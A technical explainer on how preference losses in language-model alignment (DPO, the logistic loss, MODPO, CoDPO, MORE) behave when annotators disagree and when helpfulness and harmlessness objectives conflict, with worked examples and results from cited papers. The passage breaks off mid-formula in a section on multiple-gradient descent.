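The sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their scale. Aouad and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, the error in the direction shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Previous methods for populations this varied had rates closer to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error at that rate takes 1,024 times as much data. The sign estimator avoids this slower rate because it doesn't try to learn the whole distribution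 of preferences.

For training, Aouad and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve that steepens over time. They reject convex substitutes such as the logistic and hinge losses because the usual justification for these assumes that the model can fit the data correctly, and a single utility function generally can't reproduce the choice probabilities of a mixed population. Using the logistic loss would also bring back the estimator they want to replace. Halpern and colleagues report a related result by Ge and co-authors about linear utilities. For a broad class of convex losses, there are datasets in which every person prefers A to B but the fitted utilities put B above A.

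### A test with simulated people

Aouad and colleagues compared the two losses on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini read a summary of each person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person was to prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function with 2,880 features to each persona, treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth, and drew individual votes as training data.

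With 200,000 votes, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the fitted and true weights from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs that the model ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The researchers then exaggerated the differences between the personas.

| Variance of preferences | Angle, logistic | Angle, sign | Wrong pairs, logistic | Wrong pairs, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
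| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But disagreement is probably not the main reason for the logistic loss's poor result, since multiplying the variance by 12 added only 11° to an error that was already 63°. With 2,880 weights to learn, the two methods may simply differ in how well they learn from limited data. Running both on 200 identical personas would show how much of the advantage comes from disagreement.

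They also tried a method that uses annotators' identities to sort them into groups and fits a separate utility function to each. It beat the logistic loss when it used two groups but did worse with three or five, and the sign estimator outperformed all three versions.

### When a minority cares much more

Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with an example that the sign estimator doesn't solve. Suppose 70% of people give A a utility of 1 and 30% give it −3, compared with 0 for the alternative. The average is 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 3 = −0.2, so A is the worse option. But the share of people who choose A is

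0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−3) = 0.526.

The logistic loss gives A a utility of 0.10, and the indicator loss also puts A first because A has the majority. The result about symmetric deviations does not apply, because 70% of people have utilities 1.2 above the average and 30% have utilities 2.8 below it. If the minority's utility for A falls to −100, the average drops to −29.3, but A still gets 51.2% of the votes and wins under both losses.

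On a single pair, all six basic losses favor the majority's choice. Replacing the logistic loss can only matter when several pairs share options or parameters, so that fitting one pair affects another. Even then, the new loss can't reveal that a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant, but the chatbot learns to leave it out.

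### How much average utility a method can lose

If everyone gave A a utility of 0.10, it would also get 52.6% of the votes. With one vote per person, no method can tell this population from the one in which A's average utility is −0.2. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly such confusions can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses A over B with probability σ(k · difference), where a larger k means more consistent choices. When each person compares only one pair and there are many options, every method has a distortion of at least

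D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

Suppose k = 5, and 20% of people give A a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the other 80% give A 0 and every other option 0.1. The votes on each pair of options then split almost exactly in half, so they barely distinguish A from the others, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and each of the others averages 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of the logistic loss is at most D² when the language model can move any distance from the reference model. For large k, it is at least about k, or twice the minimum.

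| k | Chance of choosing the better option at a difference of 1 | Minimum for any method | Upper limit for the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion can therefore be much larger when people choose consistently than when they choose erratically. If the model also has to stay near the reference model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it is unbounded.

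Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum D in all of these settings. It uses no utility function and looks for a random mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mixture. When one option beats every other by majority, Nash learning without a drift limit always gives that option. The indicator loss would also rank it first if every pair had equally many votes. In the earlier example this option is A, which is the best choice for population 1 but not for population 2, so a good worst-case guarantee doesn't make Nash learning the best method for every population.

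### What more information from each person buys

Several votes by the same person on the same pair reveal that person's own choice rate, and so the strength of their preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many votes this takes. If a person chooses A in w of r comparisons, one of their methods estimates the utility difference as

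H(w) − H(r − w), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0.

Unlike the log-odds, this estimate stays finite when a person always chooses A. In the example where A's average utility is −0.2, the average estimate is 0.05 with one vote per person and first becomes negative at eight votes per person.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of votes needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. If the number of votes varies randomly from person to person, a constant number is enough on average, and in one set of simulations this average was between 1 and 2.24. But the theory treats repeated votes as independent, whereas real people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Existing data also contain few repeats. In early 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three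 per user across all topics.

Shirali and colleagues use two labels from each person for an approximate correction to DPO. If m is the average utility difference and v its variance across people, then

P(A) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · v.

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. We can estimate v from two labels by the same person, which show how often people who choose A once would choose it again. In the example with an average of −0.2, v is 3.36. The first term alone predicts that A gets 45.0% of the votes. The correction raises this to 49.2%, which closes about half of the gap to the true share of 52.6%.

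An exact method exists if people fall into a few equally common types and someone of each type labels every pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree and multiplies z by the number of types in the logistic loss. Among these pairs, the probability that everyone chose A is σ(d_1 + d_2 + …), where d_i is type i's utility difference, so it depends only on the average difference. Discarding the other pairs wastes data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right answer must discard them.

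In their test, three simulated types preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training, and DPO improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test doesn't measure how much discarding data would hurt the results. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their outputs avoids discarding data but takes more computation.

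A reward model can flag responses on which people probably disagree, even without information about the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model wasn't given the type of each label. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. A drop like this is a warning that the labels follow conflicting standards, but it doesn't reveal the average utilities.

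Average utility is a debatable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. A chatbot that knows something about its users can sometimes avoid compromising between them by giving them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether such a system can achieve the lowest possible distortion for many groups of users at once. Optimising for each group separately fails when groups overlap, because a person who belongs to several groups can receive only one answer.

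## How several preference losses interfere and what their weights mean

Even a single person usually wants more than one thing from an answer. Chatbot developers often collect one set of labels for which response is more helpful and another for which is less harmful. They can then train one model on both by minimising a weighted sum:

total loss = w · helpfulness loss + (1 − w) · harmlessness loss.

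The effect of a preference weight depends on the loss function and on how well the model already satisfies each preference. The same weight of w = 0.7 on helpfulness can lead to a mild compromise between two preferences or to one overriding the other completely, so it doesn't mean that helpfulness counts for 70%.

### Opposite labels and shared parameters

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. Response A gives full instructions and response B declines. The helpfulness label favours A and the harmlessness label favours B, so the utility difference z for one label is the negative of z for the other. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so any step that lowers one loss raises the other.

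Different pairs can also interfere, because they share parameters. Suppose the model computes utility as a · detail + b · caution. In a helpfulness pair, the chosen response is more detailed by 2 and less cautious by 1. In a harmlessness pair, the chosen response is less detailed by 1 and more cautious by 2. The utility differences are then

z for helpfulness = 2a − b

z for harmlessness = 2b − a.

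Raising a helps the first pair and hurts the second. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.8, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The gradients conflict strongly, but the labels are compatible, since a = b = 3 gives both pairs a difference of 3.

With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, a logistic-loss step of size 0.5 from a = b = 0 moves the helpfulness difference to 1.03 and the harmlessness difference to −0.78. The harmlessness pair gets worse, although raising a and b equally would have improved both pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give this as a reason not to rely on weighted sums alone. With two losses, some direction lowers both unless one gradient is zero or the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A model is Pareto critical when no direction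 lowers every loss.

In this example the damage is temporary. If training continues in small steps, the harmlessness difference falls to about −1.24 and then recovers, and eventually both differences grow without limit. The weights affect how the differences change during training, but not which labels the model satisfies in the end. However, no amount of training can satisfy two opposite labels on the same pair.

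### What a weight of 0.7 buys

Put a weight of 0.7 on the label that favours A and 0.3 on its reverse. If z is the utility of A minus that of B, the total loss is

0.7 · loss(z) + 0.3 · loss(−z).

This is the same calculation as for a 70% majority of readers, or for an overwhelming preference with a 30% flip rate, so the best differences are those worked out earlier. The table shows how they change with the weight.

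| Weight on A's label | Logistic | Squared | Hinge | Bounded sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 1 | infinite |

All of these losses, as well as the indicator loss, put A first. With the logistic and squared losses, however, the weight determines the size of A's lead, so raising it from 0.51 to 0.7 increases the lead gradually. With the other losses, only which side has more weight matters, so a weight of 0.51 has the same effect as one of 0.9.

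Even the logistic compromise can shift a language model strongly towards one response. In DPO, a difference of z multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(z/β), compared with the reference model. At a weight of 0.7 and β = 0.1, the logistic loss multiplies these odds by about 4,800 and the squared loss by 55. At the same weight and β = 1, the factors are 2.3 and 1.5. A compromise in what the model writes therefore requires choosing β and the weights together.

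When two opposite labels on the same pair have equal weights, the logistic loss pulls z towards zero, so DPO restores the reference model's odds between A and B. With a symmetric loss, the two terms add up to a constant, so the pair has no effect. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the pair has the same effect under a symmetric loss as a pair with a single label of weight 0.4.

The two DPO losses on such a pair have gradients that point in opposite directions but are equal in size only at z = 0, which is why the logistic loss can reach a balance. The losses are not exact negatives of each other, although *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes them that way. The logistic loss is 0.127 at z = 2 and 2.127 at z = −2.

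Both labels still pull on z at the balance point, z = 0.85. The label for A pulls it up with a strength of 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, and the label for B pulls it down with a strength of 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. A training step that includes only one of the two labels therefore moves z away from the balance again. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. No value of z makes both expected pulls zero when two objectives clearly favour different responses, but if they favour the same response, the pull stops once the model favours it too.

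The arithmetic is the same as for flipped labels, but correcting for flips would be a mistake here because both labels are correct for what they measure.

### Nominal and effective weights

An objective's influence on a training step depends on both its nominal weight w and the slope of the loss at each of its pairs. Under the logistic loss, the slope has magnitude 0.881 for a pair at z = −2 and 0.018 for a pair at z = 4, so with equal weights the first pulls about 49 times as hard. The next table shows the share of the total pull that comes from a harmlessness pair at z = −2 with weight 0.1 when the helpfulness pair has weight 0.9.

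| Loss | Helpfulness pair at z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 16% | 45% | 84% |
| Bounded sigmoid | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Unhinged | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only the unhinged loss, whose slope never changes, keeps the effective weight at 10%. Under the logistic loss, an objective has little effect on training once the model satisfies its pairs, but its effect grows again if training on the other objective damages them. If z for the helpfulness pair falls from 4 to 0, the slope of its loss becomes 28 times as steep. The logistic loss therefore tolerates badly chosen weights, at least when the model can satisfy both objectives. The bounded sigmoid loss offers less protection, because its slope is close to zero when the model strongly contradicts a label.

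Dataset size also acts as a weight. If a developer pools 90,000 helpfulness pairs with 10,000 harmlessness pairs and averages the loss over all pairs, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, even though nobody chose them. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses the blend of two DPO datasets as such a weighted sum, with the sampling ratio as the weight.

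The scale of the utilities also affects how strongly each loss influences training. In DPO, the gradient with respect to the log probabilities has magnitude β · σ(−z), so a loss with β = 0.5 starts with a gradient five times as large as that of a loss with β = 0.1. Its gradient also shrinks sooner, because its z grows faster.

When developers train separate reward models and add their outputs, the objective whose scores vary more dominates. *ParetoSlider* (2026), which trains image generators on several rewards, shows that each reward's effective weight is proportional to its nominal weight times its standard deviation. For example, if two rewards have nominal weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first gets 71% of the effective weight.

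When reward models are trained with the logistic loss, the spread of their rewards depends partly on label quality, because flipped labels shrink the fitted differences. Adding two such rewards with equal weights can therefore give one objective more influence merely because its labels are cleaner.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation can give some terms too much influence. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with many parts, several of which are penalties that stay at zero unless something goes wrong. Scaling these penalties to the same spread as the other parts gave them as much influence as the terms they were meant to protect. In the same project, splitting one target into two parts lowered the weight of all the others, because the weights had to add up to one. Giving formulas a part of their own cut their effective weight to a quarter.

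*GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a language model often maximises that one regardless of the weights the developer assigns. Changing the weights also doesn't help if the data contain nothing to learn from, as in the OCRia-1 project, where a page gave no signal if every attempt at it failed in the same way.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model dominates it, and the results of all such models form the Pareto front. Developers often try to map the front by training a model at each of several weights, then let users pick a compromise.

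Each model can be plotted as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted score lie on a downward-sloping line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the score means sliding the line up and to the right until it touches the last available point. If the Pareto front bulges outwards, changing the weights tilts the line so that it touches each part of the front in turn. If the front has a dent, the line rests on the bumps on either side and never reaches the points between them. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives this geometric explanation in another field, economics.

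For example, suppose there are three models:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 |

None of the three dominates another, and many people would choose C. But C scores 55 at every weighting, while the better of A and B always scores at least 60, so no weighting selects C. If C scored 65 on both objectives, it would have the highest score whenever the helpfulness weight was between 0.42 and 0.58.

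The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, the Tchebycheff method, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is 90 on both axes and the weights are equal, this shortfall is 30 for A and B but 17.5 for C. The method can reach points in dents, but the maximum has kinks that slow gradient descent.

The same picture explains why some losses fit only the label with the larger weight instead of compromising between labels. For two opposite labels on one pair, plot loss(z) against loss(−z). The logistic loss gives a curve that bends towards the origin, where both losses would be zero, and each weight gives a different point on it. For the bounded sigmoid loss, the two values always add up to 1, so the plot is a straight line, and any weight other than 0.5 sends the solution to one end.

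A front need not have dents. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which a sweep reaches the whole front, chiefly that the losses become strongly convex after a suitable change of variables. An idealised version of RLHF's second stage with a finite number of situations and actions meets these conditions. Even when a sweep can reach every point, evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced models. Under the logistic loss, moving the weight on a conflicting pair from 0.5 to 0.6 changes z by 0.41, while moving it from 0.89 to 0.99 changes z by 2.5. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure the distances between the results of neighbouring models and place more weights where the gaps are wide.

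*ParetoSlider* proves that its weighted solutions are Pareto optimal for the training losses, but notes that this does not carry over directly to the rewards. A Pareto front in the losses therefore may not be a Pareto front in what people care about.

Sometimes the Pareto front is close to a single point because the objectives barely conflict. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), one pair of reward models conflicted so little that a method meant to cover many trade-offs gave nearly identical responses at every setting. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software around AI agents for two objectives at once, ended one search with a single version that was best at both. It makes sense to check how much the objectives conflict before running a sweep.

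### How often objectives conflict

The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which two objectives favour different responses. Measuring it requires labels for both objectives on the same pairs, but no training. Li and colleagues found a rate of 53.8% for helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails, a collection of responses to safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, where a pair counted as conflicting if any two objectives disagreed, the rate was 11.9% with three objectives, 15.9% with four and 17.9% with five.

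Vu and colleagues report higher conflict rates among the pairs their method selected for labelling: 50–60% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% in UltraFeedback and 58–80% in HelpSteer. These rates don't describe the datasets as a whole, because the method used newly generated responses and selected pairs whose labels were likely to change the model, which favours conflicting pairs. The labels also came from reward models, which rarely produce ties, whereas human scores on a short scale often do.

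A single response can have opposing qualities. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether the conflict rate predicts the outcome of training in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and trained models at several weights with MODPO, a variant of DPO that uses a reward model for the second objective to set target margins. They also measured how strongly the two scores correlated across responses the model gave before preference training. The last column shows the weights at which both objectives improved.

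| Dataset and second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | at every weight |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | at every weight |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | at two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | at one |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | never |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 16.4% | 0.88 | never |
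| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | never |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | never |

The prediction worked well for HelpSteer, which people had scored. Objectives that rarely conflicted improved together, and the pair with the highest conflict rate showed a clear trade-off. But it failed for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored. The second objective got worse at every weight, even though the two objectives seldom conflicted.

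The failure may reflect the measurement more than the objectives. Models trained on UltraFeedback wrote up to about 970 words per response, and over 95% of the responses in some runs repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the responses with repetition blocked, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, more than training had improved HelpSteer correctness. The reward model may just penalize repetition, or the new responses may have been better. Each model was also trained only once. A low conflict rate is therefore a reason to try training one model for both objectives, but it doesn't guarantee success.

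### Whether to remove conflicting pairs

The evidence is mixed on whether to remove conflicting pairs, which pull the model in opposite directions. Li and colleagues trained on datasets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. More conflict gave worse results on both objectives. One method trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters. With 90% conflicting pairs, it ended up close to the model before preference training, because averaging largely cancels the opposite changes learned from the same pair. But the models trained on fewer conflicting pairs covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

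When Vu and colleagues replaced the conflicting pairs in their selection with the same number of other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The two results are compatible because the model learns how to improve both objectives from pairs on which they agree, and learns from conflicting pairs which response is better on each objective when neither is better on both. A dataset made up almost entirely of conflicting pairs gives it little chance to learn how to improve both. Vu and colleagues had enough agreed pairs, and they looked for conflicting pairs the model could still learn from. They also used a method designed for conflicts to combine the gradients, so conflicting pairs might help less with a plain weighted sum.

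Annotators who have to give one overall label can't express a conflict between objectives. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose letting them answer "cannot compare", separately from "equally good". Common practice is to discard such answers, but they show where the objectives clash. "Cannot compare" should be the most likely answer when A is much better on one objective and much worse on the other, and also in the reverse case, but not between these two cases, where the options are equal. Drago and colleagues prove that no loss with the behaviour they require is convex in the utility differences, so the guarantee against local optima is lost.

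### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness pairs

Preference losses can interfere strongly even when no pair has conflicting labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mixture from 100% helpfulness to 100% harmlessness in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind scored far below 50%, the level expected from guessing, on the other. It had learned to reward features, perhaps willingness to comply, that the other labels penalised.

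Larger models were much less sensitive to the mixture. In a separate test that kept all the data, raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that large models first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. If so, the two sets of labels become compatible, as in the detail and caution example, and the weights matter less.

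*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on one objective and then on the other. It found no pairs with opposite labels between the two parts of HH-RLHF, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped, so the interference must come from shared parameters. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which training shifted the model towards the chosen response, so 50% means no overall change.

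| Training on HH-RLHF | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 38.1% | 67.0% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness only | 66.1% | 41.1% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 55.4% | 59.7% |

The second stage undid part of the first. Training in stages amounts to setting the first objective's weight to zero halfway through, so its loss no longer corrects the model when the second stage makes it worse on the first objective's pairs. Huang and colleagues also got worse results overall from training in stages. Over 99% of responses were harmless whether they trained on safety and helpfulness together or one after the other, but the helpfulness win rate was 54.4% with joint training and 39.6% in stages, where 50% is the level before preference training.

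Objectives with the same names can conflict on one dataset but not on another. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Bhandari and colleagues found that training for helpfulness alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, whereas the same kind of training lowered it on HH-RLHF.

They also measured the angle between the two objectives' gradients during the second stage. It was close to a right angle in every setting, so they conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses. But cosines are hard to interpret in models this large. Two random directions in a billion-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.00003, so even a tiny value can reflect a real relationship. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 over all parameters in cases where significant correlations existed. Small opposing components could also add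 up over many steps.

Other papers do report opposing gradients. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the gradients for a user's task and for safety pointed in opposing directions throughout training when a quarter of the user's data was harmful. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the angle between gradients separately for each attention head, a small component of the network, because an average over the whole model can hide a conflict confined to a few parts.

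## Methods for balancing conflicting preference losses

The simplest way to handle conflicting losses is to keep the weighted sum, try several weightings, and choose the one with the best compromise on held-out labels for every objective. This needs no new code, but each weighting requires a full training run. In steps of 0.25, two objectives have five possible weightings and four have 35.

More elaborate methods are designed to find a better compromise between the losses or to need fewer training runs. The fair comparison is with the best weighted sum from a sweep over fixed weights. Beating equal weights is weak evidence for a method, because other fixed weights might have beaten them too.

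### Choosing or reweighting the pairs

In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) change the data instead of the loss. They call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. In their first test, they used DPO to make a Llama 3 model harmless and then trained it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often its answers beat those it gave before any preference training.

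| Pairs in the helpfulness stage | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Consistent pairs protected harmlessness, but only a fifth of the helpfulness gain remained. The full method, reward consistency sampling, therefore builds new pairs:

1. For each prompt, generate eight responses and add the two original ones.
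2. Score all ten on every objective, by default with the implicit utilities of DPO models trained on one objective each.
3. Among the 45 possible pairs, keep those in which one response wins on every objective.
4. Train on the remaining pair with the largest gap in helpfulness.

This gave 84.4% harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%, compared with 76.5% and 63.7% when they pooled the original datasets. On HelpSteer2, new pairs without the consistency condition raised the helpfulness win rate from 60.2% to 69.6% but left harmlessness at about 70%. Adding the condition raised harmlessness to 84.2% but lowered the helpfulness win rate to 62.9%. Xu and colleagues pooled the datasets at only one ratio, so tuning the ratio might have narrowed the gap.

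Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, keep the conflicting pairs but give them less weight. In their setting, each response has a cost, such as its length or the fact that its answer is wrong, and a pair conflicts if the chosen response costs more. Before training, they compute

ρ = total cost saved on agreeing pairs / total extra cost on conflicting pairs.

Suppose 60 chosen responses are on average 100 words longer than the rejected ones, and 40 are on average 90 words shorter. Then ρ = (40 × 90)/(60 × 100) = 0.6. If ρ is at least 1, the agreeing pairs should offset the conflicting ones, and ordinary DPO is enough. Otherwise, CoDPO lowers the weights of the conflicting pairs until their average weight is ρ, with the largest cuts for the most severe conflicts. During training, it also adds an amount proportional to the cost difference to z, so that the influence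 of conflicting pairs fades sooner. A step takes no longer than in DPO, except that CoDPO checks the cost every 500 steps.

Liu and Yan tested ρ by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at five average weights. On all six datasets, ρ correctly predicted whether ordinary DPO would raise the cost. But on four of the five datasets that needed correction, ρ was higher than the weight at which the cost stopped rising (0.80 against 0.50 in the worst case), so some of the rise would remain. On four datasets, removing conflicting pairs altogether lost 59–93% of what DPO had learned about preferences.

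The case for CoDPO as a whole is weaker. In the main comparison on HelpSteer2, DPO increased the expected length by 59 characters and CoDPO by only 18.7. But in the test of five weights, DPO increased it by only 20 characters, with the same probability of preferring the chosen response. In that test, DPO also increased wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, by 5.9 percentage points, less than CoDPO's 8.2. Most of CoDPO's advantage therefore disappears unless the set-ups differed.

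### A second objective as a margin

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced MODPO, which builds the second objective into the logistic loss as a target margin. Suppose the combined utility is w times helpfulness plus 1 − w times harmlessness. DPO's implicit utility difference z should then equal w · d + (1 − w) · m, where d is the difference in helpfulness and m the difference in harmlessness. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels supplies m. Solving for d gives

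d = (z − (1 − w) · m) / w,

and MODPO minimises log(1 + e^(−d)) over the helpfulness labels.

In the lock-picking example, suppose 88% of annotators find the instructions more helpful than the refusal, so d = 2. Suppose also that the reward model scores the instructions 3 lower than the refusal on harmlessness. With w = 0.7, the best z is 0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 3 = 0.5, so the language model still leans towards the instructions. With w = 0.5, the best z is −0.5, so it leans towards refusing, even though most of the labels in the loss favour the instructions.

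The weight has a clearer meaning here than in a sum of losses. At w = 0.7, one unit of helpfulness is worth 2.3 units of harmlessness. But the size of a unit still depends on the reward model and shrinks when labels are flipped. Like other margins in the logistic loss, z has no upper limit when a pair has only one label.

MODPO needs a reward model for every objective except one, and a new language model for each weighting. Xu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness. It reached a helpfulness win rate of 79.0% with 42.5% harmless responses, compared with 72.3% and 56.5% for two-stage DPO. The two results may just be different points on the same Pareto front. MODPO also improved on both objectives with the new consistent pairs, reaching 81.4% and 65.0%.

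### Weights that adapt during training

A method can also adjust the weights during training instead of fixing them. At every step, GroupDRO multiplies each objective's weight by e^(η · loss) and then rescales the weights to add up to one, with η controlling how fast they change. The objective with the highest loss gains weight. If two objectives put opposite labels on the same pair, this reweighting pushes z towards zero, where their losses are equal, regardless of the balance the user wanted.

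Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, adapt the weights of several datasets while training one reward model. At each step, their method, MORE, does the following:

1. Draw a batch that contains pairs from every dataset.
2. Compute each dataset's gradient, but only for the final layer, which produces the reward.
3. Find the weights, non-negative and adding up to one, that make the weighted sum of these gradients as short as possible.
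4. Smooth the weights over successive batches and update the whole model with the weighted loss.

Using only the final layer keeps the overhead small. Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on five datasets and measured the accuracy of its rewards.

| Training | Helpful | Harmless | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets pooled | 57.1% | 52.6% | 60.1% |
| One after another, harmless last | 60.5% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
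| MORE | 58.5% | 61.9% | 62.4% |

More than four fifths of MORE's gain over pooling came from the harmless dataset, whose preferences conflict with those in the other four. A fixed, higher weight on that dataset might have achieved the same gain, but the comparison doesn't include one. Training on the datasets in sequence did slightly better than MORE when the harmless data came last, but worse when it came in any of the other four positions tested.

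Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, work with rewards in reinforcement learning, not with pairwise losses. One of their two methods keeps the user's weights and multiplies the whole weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV measures how far the latest model extends the Pareto front found so far. The factor is 0.5 if there is no progress and approaches 2 if there is a lot. It is the same for every objective, so it changes how strongly the model learns but not the balance between objectives.

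Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and three sets of weights. Their first method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. One of those wins was probably chance, because it used GRPO. GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread among responses to the same prompt, which cancels any factor common to those rewards. The second method, for users who have no weights in mind, changes the balance between the objectives based on how much the model benefits overall from learning each one. Lu and colleagues report that it produced better Pareto fronts than the three sets of fixed weights.

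### Multiple-gradient descent

MORE's rule for choosing weights comes from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA. For two losses with gradients g₁ and g₂, MGDA finds the λ between 0 and 1 that makes

λ · g₁ + (1 − λ) · g₂

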